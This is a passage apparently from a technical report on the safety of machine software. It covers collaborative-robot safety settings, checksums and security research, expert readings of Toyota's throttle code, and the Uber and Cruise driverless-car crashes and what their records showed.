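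### What a measurement on site can confirm

The 2025 edition requires integrators who use power and force limiting to measure contact forces and pressures. An annex describes the measuring instruments, which use springs and damping material to imitate the human body. The integrator puts an instrument in the arm's path, lets the arm hit it and compares the reading with the limit for that part of the body.

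A measurement is much better evidence than a calculation, because it tests the real arm with its own gripper, brakes and software. If the reading is too high, the setting is wrong, whatever the calculation predicted. But a good reading applies only to one spot on the path, with one load and one direction of motion. Malm warns that a small change in position can change the result enormously. The integrator has to choose the worst points from experience. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that simulation could help find them. They also expect the extra measuring and paperwork to make even simple installations more expensive.

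To test separation monitoring, an integrator can time how long the loaded arm takes to stop at full speed and full reach, and can walk towards it to see whether the scanner reacts at the right distance. Repeating these tests after the change would have caught the problem with the heavier load. But the tests cannot show that the arm will stop as quickly next year, or that the plant will never give it a heavier part.

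### Who can read and change the settings

The robot's maker writes the safety functions, the integrator enters the values, and the plant runs the robot with both. According to *Universal Robots' Safety Configuration*, a page of the company's manual, anyone at the arm's control screen can view the limits, but changing them requires a safety password. The protection this gives depends on who in the plant knows the password.

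Someone can read the stored settings without knowing how the software uses them. A screen may show a speed limit but not how the controller filters a noisy sensor reading or how quickly it lets the arm speed up again. Hartmann and colleagues report that, under the 2025 edition, the instruction handbook must now describe each safety function with its performance level, inputs, outputs, response times and parameter settings. For separation monitoring, it must also give the stopping distances.

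Most of the good reasons to change settings after installation concern productivity. Himmelsbach and colleagues point out that ordinary sensors do not distinguish delivery vehicles from people, so the robot slows for both. They propose using thermal cameras to tell them apart, so that the robot can keep a shorter distance from vehicles. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* describes a camera box that records where people stand in the cell over time. Software uses the record to propose new safety settings and compares them with the old ones for cost, cycle time and floor space. Such a record can show that a zone is too small for the way people work. It is weaker grounds for shrinking a zone, because a corner that nobody entered during the recording may be where a technician stands during a breakdown.

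### What a checksum shows

The standard's main tool for controlling such changes is the checksum. Robot makers display it on the control screen, often as a four-character code, so an inspector can check it in a few seconds without reading every limit.

Controllers also use checksums to check their own settings. *Universal Robots' C283 Safety system*, part of the company's list of error messages, includes a fault that appears when the safety system and the operator's software have configurations with different checksums. *BEHCO Checksum Utility*, an add-on listed by the company, lets external equipment continuously monitor the checksum and report changes. According to its description, changed settings could disqualify a cell in a compliance audit.

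A checksum can change even when the safety limits have not. In a discussion on ABB's user forum, *Does rewriting the Safety of Safemove without applying any changes*, one user had heard from a company representative that the checksum depends partly on the date and time of saving. If so, saving an unchanged configuration again would produce a new checksum. This is second-hand, but if staff see checksums change harmlessly, they may stop investigating the changes.

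A more serious limitation is that the checksum covers only the stored numbers. When the packing arm's load rose and the required distance increased from 1.19 to 1.61 metres, the settings did not change, so the checksum would still have matched. It would also match if the brakes had worn or someone had knocked the scanner out of alignment.

### Learning the safety logic from outside

The gap between the displayed settings and the software's actual behaviour is wide enough that researchers have trained neural networks to bridge it. Two 2025 papers by the same four researchers at the Politecnico di Milano, a technical university in Italy, start from the observation that the people who program a robot's tasks often do not know when its safety functions will slow it down. In *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025)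 write that one could in theory extract the logic behind these slowdowns from the risk assessment or the controller, but that in practice it is often specific to the manufacturer and hidden from the user, and that even when it can be retrieved, turning it into usable equations takes a lot of manual work.

Their alternative is to watch the robot. Most robots report their current speed as a fraction of normal speed. The researchers recorded this fraction ten times a second, along with the positions and destinations of the robot and the person, then trained a network to predict the slowdown.

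The companion paper, *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration*, compares several kinds of network. Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 runs of a box-moving task in which the robot slowed in steps, from full speed to three quarters, a half, a quarter and zero, as the person came closer. One network sorted each situation into a step and another estimated the speed directly. Both had a typical error of about 2 percent of full speed when the person's position was exact, and 4 to 5 percent when the researchers added position errors of about 5 centimetres. The researchers write that the sorting network did better, but in their table of results the other network has smaller errors at every level of noise. The sorting network was better at predicting the speed at a later moment. Two networks with a built-in memory for sequences did much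 worse, probably because they needed more data.

In the real test, a Universal Robots UR5e packed small boxes, much like the arm in this section's example, while a person inspected, packed and refilled. Ninety minutes of recording gave the network about 54,000 readings. The robot then used the network's predictions to choose which of four boxes to fill next, so that it would work away from the person.

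| How the robot chose a box | Time per task, full boxes replaced at once | Time per task, boxes replaced together |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 24.7 s | 24.9 s |
| Farthest from the person at that moment | 24.5 s | 25.1 s |
| Smallest predicted slowdown | 18.6 s | 20.2 s |

The predictions cut the time per task by about 25 percent in one arrangement and 19 percent in the other. Moving away from the person's current position did not help, because the person kept walking to other stations.

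In simulation, the researchers also tested what happens when the robot has an inaccurate model of its own safety function. The robot took 20.1 seconds per task when it chose at random, 17.7 with an accurate model, and 19.3 with a model that put every distance threshold 20 percent too far out. That error eliminated two thirds of the time saved by the accurate model.

These errors wasted time but did not endanger anyone, because the network only chose the next task and the safety function still controlled the speed. The researchers had written the "hidden" logic themselves as a step function, so they could check the predictions against it. A commercial controller may behave in more complicated ways, for example by reacting differently to someone walking away.

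An inspector might still use the method. Recordings of position and speed show the distance at which an arm actually slows down, and the inspector could compare that with the distances in the safety file. The comparison would reveal a setting that has no effect, or one that differs from what the plant's staff believe it to be. It could not rule out a dangerous response to an approach that nobody made during the recording.

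### When someone changes the settings on purpose

A checksum and a password work well against accidents and careless changes, but they may not stop a deliberate intruder. Breiling, Dieber and colleagues (2017) argued in *Safety nicht ohne Security in der kollaborativen Robotik* that moving safety mechanisms into software for flexibility also exposes them to the same attacks as ordinary software, so designers have to consider safety and security together.

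Two groups supplied evidence that year. In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues studied the standard design of industrial robots, which they said nobody had yet analysed systematically for security. The team came from the Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro, and one member, Andrea Maria Zanchettin, later co-wrote the two papers on hidden safety logic. In its summary, Trend Micro reported outdated software and weak login systems, and described five classes of attack, including one that altered the controller's parameters. The researchers also found tens of thousands of industrial devices with public internet addresses, but could say only that these might include robots.

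The other group, at the security firm IOActive, found nearly 50 vulnerabilities in robots from six makers. According to *SecurityWeek's Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots*, they then demonstrated, without attacking a working factory, that a remote attacker could change a collaborative arm's safety settings, which could lead to physical harm.

An operator would probably not have noticed such a change by watching the arm. A raised force limit has no visible effect until the arm hits something, and a raised speed limit has none until a program uses the extra speed. Comparing the checksum with the safety file could reveal the change, unless the intruder had also tampered with the software that displays the checksum. A separate device that monitors the settings, or a repeat of the contact measurement, would provide more independent evidence.

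The trade magazine Drives & Controls reported that ABB, one of the largest robot makers, welcomed the suggestions from Milan and Trend Micro and began work on a response plan for its current products. IOActive told Universal Robots about its findings in January 2017, and in August its researcher Lucas Apa said that the company had not yet repaired the flaws. A Universal Robots spokesman told Fortune (2017) that the company knew of the report, monitored "any potential vulnerability, not just cyber-security" and put its products through rigorous safety certification. That certification does not show that the settings are secure, because a safety function can meet its target for random hardware failures and still enforce a limit that an intruder has changed.

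In 2019, Alias Robotics, a robot security firm with a commercial interest in the subject, reported more flaws in three Universal Robots models. It later accused Universal Robots of knowingly ignoring security, and wrote that the company had still not reacted to IOActive's earlier reports.

In 2020 Trend Micro and the Politecnico di Milano studied the languages and tools that people use to program industrial machines. *Trend Micro's Unveiling the Hidden Risks of Industrial Automation Programming* warned that these could contain "virtually undetectable" vulnerabilities and malicious code. ABB said that it had fixed the problems and knew of no affected customers, according to Insurance Journal's *Increasingly Popular Industrial Robots Are Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks, Report Warns* (2020). The consortium behind ROS-Industrial, an open-source software project for industrial robots, reduced the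 risk from flaws in its code, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed the flaws. Kuka, another large robot maker, replied that ROS-Industrial was not its product and that users decide whether to connect it.

Newer rules partly address this problem. Hartmann and colleagues found nothing on cybersecurity in the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, but the 2025 edition requires an assessment of cyber threats and measures against unauthorised access to the controls. The EU's new Machinery Regulation also makes it a legal duty to protect safety software from corruption.

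Neither can do much for arms already in use. Drives & Controls reported the Milan researchers' concern that robots stay in service so long that their makers may be unable to update every version, and that plants may put off updates to avoid stopping production. A plant that does update the safety software must then confirm that the distances, forces and stopping times still match those in the safety file.

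## Toyota's throttle software: two expert readings of the same code

Two teams of experts read Toyota's throttle software at length and still disagreed about whether it had made cars accelerate on their own. Users of the Therac-25, by contrast, asked for its source code and never got it.

In older cars, a mechanical linkage connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that controls engine power by letting in air. Starting with the 2002 model year, Toyota replaced this linkage in the Camry with sensors that read the pedal's position, a computer that calculates how far to open the throttle, and a motor that moves it. The same computer runs safety functions that limit the throttle or cut the fuel when they detect a fault.

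Some drivers reported that their Toyotas sped up on their own, which engineers call unintended acceleration. In August 2009, four people died near San Diego in a Toyota-made Lexus that had reached more than 100 miles per hour. Investigators blamed a floor mat that had trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota recalled cars for loose mats and sticking pedals, but many complaints fitted neither cause. In 2010 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked NASA to examine the electronics.

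### Four months in Toyota's offices

NASA published its findings in *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)* (2011). A software appendix, *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, describes how the team worked. From mid-April to mid-August 2010, its members studied the 2005 Camry's engine software, which had comments in Japanese. They worked in offices that Toyota controlled and had agreed not to take any code away. Toyota supplied the computers, flew in engineers and answered more than 100 requests.

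The team examined more than 280,000 lines of code. It used static analysers, programs that search code for suspicious patterns without running it, and built working models of the throttle functions, which it compared with test rigs and real cars. For six parts of the software it used model checking, the method researchers later applied to the Therac-25. Three parts passed, and the check of a fourth was inconclusive. The other two had possible problems, but only with delays the team considered unrealistic, and it could not connect the problems to unintended acceleration.

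Ideally, the team would have tested a single claim about the whole throttle system, for example that the throttle never opens fully unless the driver fully presses the pedal. This would have required a simulation of every input the software receives from the car. Toyota didn't have one, and the team didn't have time to build one.

Global variables were another obstacle. A global variable is a value that any part of a program can read or change, so one task may change it while another is using it. The Therac-25's editing fault also involved tasks that shared variables. NASA counted between 9,273 and 11,528 global variables in the Camry, depending on the method. Toyota said its engineers had checked access to them by hand. NASA's team estimated that a thorough check would take 17 to 34 weeks, at least as long as its entire software study. It instead inspected a small random sample and found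 no errors.

With the tools it used, NASA found no software defect that would cause unintended acceleration by itself. It described two hypothetical ways the electronics could cause it without leaving an error code. Two faults in the pedal sensors could together produce the same signals as a pressed pedal, or the main processor could open the throttle while still running the engine normally. NASA found no path in the code that led to the second failure.

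NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings drivers had reported. But it added that the lack of proof that they were at fault "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of testing or analysis could prove such complex software free of errors. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood announced the result less carefully, saying "the verdict is in" and that there was no electronic cause of high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas.

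### Eighteen months for the plaintiffs

In 2007 a 2005 Camry driven by Jean Bookout crashed in Oklahoma. The crash seriously injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Bookout and Schwarz's family sued Toyota, and their lawyers hired two software experts.

Michael Barr, a consultant on software built into machines, led a team that had access to the code for about 18 months in a secure room in Maryland. He presented the results to the jury in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis* (Barr, 2013). Philip Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, testified about the system's design and how Toyota developed it. He notes in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014) that he did not see the source code himself.

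Barr's team started from NASA's work and found that some of what NASA had relied on was wrong or incomplete.

| | NASA's understanding | Barr's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Error correction in the main processor's memory | present | absent |
| Backup copies of critical values | kept | missing for the throttle command and the operating system's data |
| Use of the stack, before recursion | 41 percent | 94 percent |
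| Software in the monitor chip | not supplied | reviewed |

Error correction is extra circuitry that detects and repairs a bit that has flipped between 0 and 1, for example after radiation hits the chip. NASA had counted it among the system's protections. According to Barr, NASA had been told that the memory had it.

The program consisted of 24 tasks that took turns on the processor, and the operating system kept a list of which tasks were active. Flipping one bit in that list could stop a task while the others continued, a failure engineers call task death.

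Barr was most concerned about a software task he called Task X. It calculated the throttle angle from the pedal's position and also ran all five fail-safe modes that NASA had described. If Task X stopped running, the throttle could stay at its last setting, the accelerator would stop working, and the functions meant to handle such a failure would stop too. Most of the error codes that a mechanic might later look for also depended on Task X.

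A software fault could damage the list as well. The stack is the area of memory where a program keeps temporary data for the functions it is running. Toyota had reserved 4,096 bytes for it and told NASA that the program needed at most 1,688. That estimate excluded recursion, in which a function calls itself, directly or through others, and uses more of the stack each time. Toyota said this could happen only once on any path. NASA traced one case in which it happened twice, but did not establish that this caused any harm.

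Barr found that the estimate had also missed about 350 functions and the operating system's needs. He calculated that the software could use 94 percent of the stack, which left about 250 bytes for recursion. Toyota had argued that a stack overflow would restart the computer, and that no restart had occurred in testing. But Koopman points out that the memory next to the stack held the operating system's data, which an overflow could damage without causing a restart.

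The Camry also had a watchdog, a timer that restarts the computer unless the software regularly resets it. A well-designed watchdog is reset only if every task is still working. In the Camry, a routine driven by a hardware timer reset the watchdog, so it could fail to detect that most tasks, including Task X, had stopped working.

The function that calculated the throttle angle was hard to test. Engineers measure a function's complexity by counting the independent paths through it, and Koopman cites a guideline that functions scoring above 50 are untestable. In the Camry, 67 functions exceeded that number. The throttle angle function scored 146, was 1,300 lines long and had no plan for testing it separately. A high score makes it harder to show that a function has no faults, though it doesn't mean that the function has one.

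### Stopping tasks on purpose

Experts on both sides ran fault-injection tests, deliberately stopping the Camry's software tasks one at a time to see how the system responded. According to Barr's summary, the watchdog caught the loss of one of the 24 tasks. Stopping any of four others stalled the engine, and stopping any of another four, including Task X, triggered a protection only if the driver then moved a pedal. The loss of each of the remaining 15 went undetected in at least one test. Eight of those 15 tasks controlled the engine's spark and did not set the throttle, so the result is less serious than it sounds.

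In one test of Task X, the car was accelerating back to a cruise-control speed of 68 miles per hour when the engineers stopped the task. The car passed 90 miles per hour, and no fail-safe acted until the driver braked. In another test, the driver was pressing both pedals when the task stopped. The car continued at about 45 miles per hour for more than 30 seconds, and the fail-safe acted only when the driver's foot came completely off the brake.

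Both results depend on the monitor chip, a second processor that checked the main one. It could detect that Task X had stopped by comparing brake signals, but only when the driver pressed or released the brake. If the task stopped while the driver was accelerating, pressing the brake would normally close the throttle. If the driver was already braking, the chip would not respond until the driver released the brake, which most people would be very unlikely to do in a runaway car.

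The tests are good evidence that losing Task X could be dangerous, but neither one reproduced Bookout's crash. Barr testified that she was not using cruise control, and his theory assumed that she had not pressed the wrong pedal. If she had taken her foot off the accelerator before braking, Task X would normally have closed the throttle within 8 milliseconds, before the task died. So either something else then reopened the throttle, or the task died earlier and the monitor chip's check also failed. Barr answered that a single event could both kill the task and change the throttle command, because memory corruptions are "like ricocheting bullets". That is possible, but nobody showed that it happened in her car.

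The tests also say nothing about how often a task dies by itself. Koopman made a rough estimate for hardware faults. He assumed one fault per chip every 100,000 hours, 2 percent of them dangerous, and 430,000 Camrys driven for an hour a day:

430,000 × 365 × 0.02 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 31 dangerous faults a year

The estimate covers one chip in a single year's production, before any fail-safe acts. NASA found that drivers typically reported unintended acceleration about once a year per 100,000 vehicles, or about four times a year for a fleet of that size. The two figures are compatible, because fail-safes catch some faults and many others would not open the throttle. For the same reason, we can't work out from Koopman's figure how many cars accelerated because of a fault.

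### The evidence in Toyota's favour

Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator by mistake and braked too late. Its software expert testified that no realistic fault explained the crash and that the fail-safes would catch any realistic failure. There was no trace of a software fault to contradict this. Barr conceded that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty, but he blamed that on the design, because restarting the car erased the evidence. The 2005 Camry's data recorder also stored nothing from before a crash.

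Drivers had reported sudden acceleration long before electronic throttles existed. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2015) describes an investigation of about 60 million General Motors cars built between 1973 and 1986. Nine in ten of the cars in accidents had no cruise control, the only electronic system that could have opened the throttle. NHTSA concluded that many of the drivers had pressed the wrong pedal, though they often still believed they had been braking. NASA found no consistent rise in complaints when Toyota models switched to the electronic throttle, but it did find a rise after publicity.

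Toyota could also point to the brakes, which worked independently of the throttle and should normally overpower the engine. Koopman replied that pumping the brake pedal with the throttle open uses up the vacuum that assists the brakes. He cites NHTSA measurements in which holding a car against a wide-open throttle took an average of 175 pounds of force without the vacuum, compared with 15 to 44 pounds with it.

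Recorders in newer cars stored data from the last few seconds before a crash. The Federal Register's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2016) gives the data from a 2010 Lexus that hit a building while the driver was parking. She said she was braking when the car surged.

| Seconds before airbag trigger | Speed (mph) | Accelerator | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 2.5 | released | off |
| 3.8 | 1.2 | 8 percent | off |
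| 2.8 | 2.5 | 27 percent | off |
| 1.8 | 3.7 | 26 percent | off |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 22 percent | off |
| 0 | 9.9 | fully pressed | on |

The last row shows both pedals pressed, but not necessarily at the same moment, because the recorder received the brake signal immediately while the accelerator reading could be half a second old. NHTSA concluded that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and then moved to the brake just before the impact.

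Her husband, who filed the petition, objected that the accelerator reading passed through the engine computer, so a software fault could have falsified it. NHTSA replied that nobody, including the experts who had testified against Toyota, had identified a specific, reproducible way this could happen. It also cited another computer in the car that read the pedals directly and had recorded no moment when both were pressed. But that record would be the same if she had pressed only the brake during the surge.

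The recorder was less helpful in the 2014 Corolla crash that led to the petition NHTSA denied in 2015. It showed no braking and no added pressure on the accelerator before the impact, although the car gained almost 4 miles per hour. NHTSA attributed the gain to a brief press of the accelerator between two readings, which were a second apart. Its engineers showed in tests that the recorder could miss such a press, so the explanation is plausible, but the data cannot confirm it.

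Barr told the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies that he had tried to contact NHTSA about his findings while it was considering the Corolla petition, but that nobody had replied. In the consultancy's *NHTSA Denies Toyota Unintended Acceleration Defect Petition*, he also defended his team's analysis as the more extensive one.

### What reading the code can establish

On October 24, 2013, the jury found against Toyota. It awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's estate, and Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. Jurors in a US civil case generally decide what is more likely than not. This jury had to consider three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the code could fail in this way, whether it did in this crash, and whether Toyota had built it with due care.

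It is much easier for a code review to show that a failure is possible than to show that it is impossible. If reviewers find a path to a dangerous state and a test confirms it, the question is largely settled, as it is for what can happen after Task X dies. NASA did not find a path, which was useful evidence, but Barr weakened that evidence by reporting that the memory lacked error correction and the stack was nearly full.

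Reading the code cannot establish what happened in a particular crash, because cars that didn't crash run the same code. Investigators need a record from the car itself, but NASA noted that neither the car nor any diagnostic tool could capture the state of the software before an incident. The plaintiffs' experts therefore relied on about 150 feet of skid marks, witnesses' accounts and the absence of a mechanical fault. A jury can reasonably base compensation on such evidence, but an engineer trying to prevent the next crash still doesn't know which fault to repair.

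Code review is most useful for judging whether a company took due care, especially alongside the company's development records. Koopman reports that Toyota had no bug-tracking system, no formal specifications and only informal reviews of some modules. Barr counted more than 80,000 violations of MISRA C, a set of coding rules for the car industry.

Some evidence favoured Toyota. MISRA C was voluntary, and US law did not require anyone to certify a car's software. One of NASA's static analysers gave 0.74 warnings per thousand raw lines of code, a rate that NASA associated with well-managed development. The jury could find that Toyota had been careless without knowing which line of code had failed, but carelessness alone does not show that the software caused the crash.

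### Europe's answer: changing what the victim must prove

Bookout's lawyers could examine the code because US courts let each side in a lawsuit demand evidence from the other. Many European courts give claimants much less access, and few injured people could pay for 18 months of expert work. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, addresses both problems. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly counts software as a product. Robots sold before then remain under the 1985 rules.

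An injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless, because liability does not depend on fault. Due care, which code review is best suited to assess, therefore matters less than it did in Oklahoma.

Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help with code like Toyota's, which had thousands of global variables and comments in Japanese. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective.

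Even full disclosure may not be enough, as the Toyota case shows, so the directive adds another presumption. If technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, and the claimant shows that the disputed point is likely, the court must presume that point. The maker can then try to rebut it. National judges will decide what counts as excessively difficult.

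Industry groups objected that this effectively reverses the burden of proof and that disclosure could expose trade secrets. The first objection has some force, since NASA said that nobody could prove software like Toyota's free of errors. But a maker could defend itself without such proof by showing that the product worked properly in the accident. The best evidence would be a record of what the controller had sensed and commanded, and without one the presumption will be harder to rebut. Even a good record may be hard to interpret if the machine learned to recognise people from examples.

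The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in place by December 9, 2026. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025. If a country is late, an injured person there cannot sue a private company directly under the directive, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The directive helps only after someone has been hurt, while the EU Machinery Regulation governs regulators' access to source code before an accident.

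## Two driverless-car accidents: reconstructing what the software decided

The experts who read Toyota's code had no record of what the software had done in Jean Bookout's car. Self-driving cars keep such records, partly because developers need them to improve the software, so they are probably the best-documented robots to have injured people. In 2018 a test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. In 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco.

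### Tempe: 5.6 seconds from detection to impact

At about 10 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. The operator, an Uber employee, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The timeline below comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is a US agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Uber gave the agency data from the whole trip and a playback of what the sensors had detected. Investigators compared Uber's data with data from Volvo's own recorders in the car, and the two agreed on how the car had moved.

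The system monitored the road with eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a typical goal for that kind of object, such as following its lane, and from the object's tracking history, meaning the places where the system had already detected it.

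| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | standing still |
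| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, collision imminent |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's lane, collision imminent |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history and then usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough to build a new history, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a car or a cyclist would, although she was walking across it. It never labelled her a pedestrian. A pedestrian label would have helped only if it had lasted, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk and could predict a crossing only from their tracked movement.

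At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software started what Uber called action suppression. For one second it held back the brakes while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over, but did not alert her. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

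After the pause, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Uber had limited the braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. The car could not avoid a collision within those limits, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

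The logged speeds suggest that removing the pause alone would have achieved little unless Uber had also relaxed its braking limits. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began. Braking within Uber's limits from that moment would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 miles per hour, because the braking force would have built up so slowly. Braking as hard as the road allowed could have come close to stopping the car. Recognising the danger sooner would have helped much more. The car was a little under 50 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, and could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's limits.

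The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one of two conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. In the simulation, its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the result is probably optimistic.

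### Learned labels, written rules and management

The changing labels were most likely errors by a neural network trained on examples, since self-driving cars generally label objects this way. The rest of the software's behaviour followed from rules that programmers had written: discard an object's history when its label changes, treat unknown objects as stationary, and wait a second before emergency braking. The programmers had also made no allowance for jaywalkers.

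Because of these rules, the unreliable label kept the software from predicting where she was going. A person pushing a bicycle may be hard to classify, but the radar and lidar had detected something near the road for more than five seconds, and its successive positions showed that it was moving towards the car's lane. Uber could fix this without finding out why the labels kept changing. After the crash, it made the software keep an object's history when its label changed. It also allowed the system to use its maximum permitted braking to make a collision less severe, and it left Volvo's emergency braking on.

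The other causes lay with management. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019), and the unit that tested the cars had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. The remaining operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and up about 1 second before it.

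The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax oversight. That order is open to question, because Uber relied mainly on the operator in an emergency, on a route its cars had driven about 50,000 times, and its software gave her no warning until 0.2 seconds before the impact. But the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

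The records helped investigators check what people said. The operator told them that just before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, which showed the route and let her flag unusual events, but its log showed no input from her in the last 19 minutes. The video from the car was misleading about how early someone could have seen Herzberg. She becomes visible in it only about 2 seconds before the impact, but investigators who went to the site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than in the video.

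### San Francisco: the wrong kind of collision

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes of what followed. According to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected, labelled and tracked both the woman and the other car until the two collided.

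Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the taxi moved to the right and "braked aggressively". Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the taxi slowed only marginally, a fraction of a second before it hit the pedestrian. Both accounts can be true if the braking began too late to reduce the speed much. Smart Cities Dive gives the impact speed as 18.6 miles per hour.

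The taxi then stopped, and a part of its software called the collision detection subsystem estimated who was involved, which part of the car had made contact and how severe the collision was. The subsystem then chose between staying put and pulling over. Pulling over is sensible after a light scrape along the side, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another accident.

This time the woman was on the ground in front of the taxi. Exponent found that the software failed to detect where she was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. The software classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi headed for the outermost lane and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

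The rule for choosing a response worked as intended, but its input described the collision incorrectly. A more cautious rule might still have prevented the dragging. The software had tracked the woman correctly moments before, so the designers could have required the car to stay still whenever a person close to it disappeared from view.

All 950 copies of the software in Cruise's driverless fleet had the defect. After about three weeks of searching old driving data and simulating similar situations, Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles without another such collision to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a repair had brought the rate below one per 10 million miles.

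The mistake affected Cruise's whole fleet, and a single software update could correct it. Cruise reported that with the update, the taxi would have stayed still on October 2. The company had already installed it in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless cars before they returned to service.

### What Cruise told the regulators

The day after the accident, Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the road safety regulator NHTSA and San Francisco officials. In these and other meetings it played, or tried to play, a video that showed the taxi pulling over with the woman underneath. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that Cruise's staff "did not verbally point out these facts", even though technical problems kept some officials from seeing that part of the video. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully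 short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes this finding, along with the firm's conclusion that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead.

On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, stating in part that the company had failed to disclose the dragging in their meeting, as Cruise later acknowledged.

The law firm was not a neutral investigator. Smith (2024) points out that its clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover General Motors' own. In Cruise's favour, he also notes that the company mentioned the dragging in a written report it later sent to NHTSA.

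Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) lists five state and federal agencies that were investigating Cruise, including the Department of Justice. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff. The taxi had recorded the dragging, but the officials at those first meetings depended on the company to show them the recording.

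### Robots at work leave fewer records

Accidents with workplace robots rarely get this kind of attention. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, counted 41 deaths. Layne works at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US research agency for workplace safety. The official database had no separate code for robots, so he searched its descriptions of fatal accidents for words such as "robot" and "driverless".

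Stationary robots were involved in 34 of the 41 cases, and in 32 of the 41 the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance. Where the description named the task, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The total is uncertain, because EHS Today reports that NIOSH had earlier found at least 61 deaths for the shorter period from 1992 to 2015. Layne notes that there is no agreed definition of a robot, so the two counts may have used different ones.

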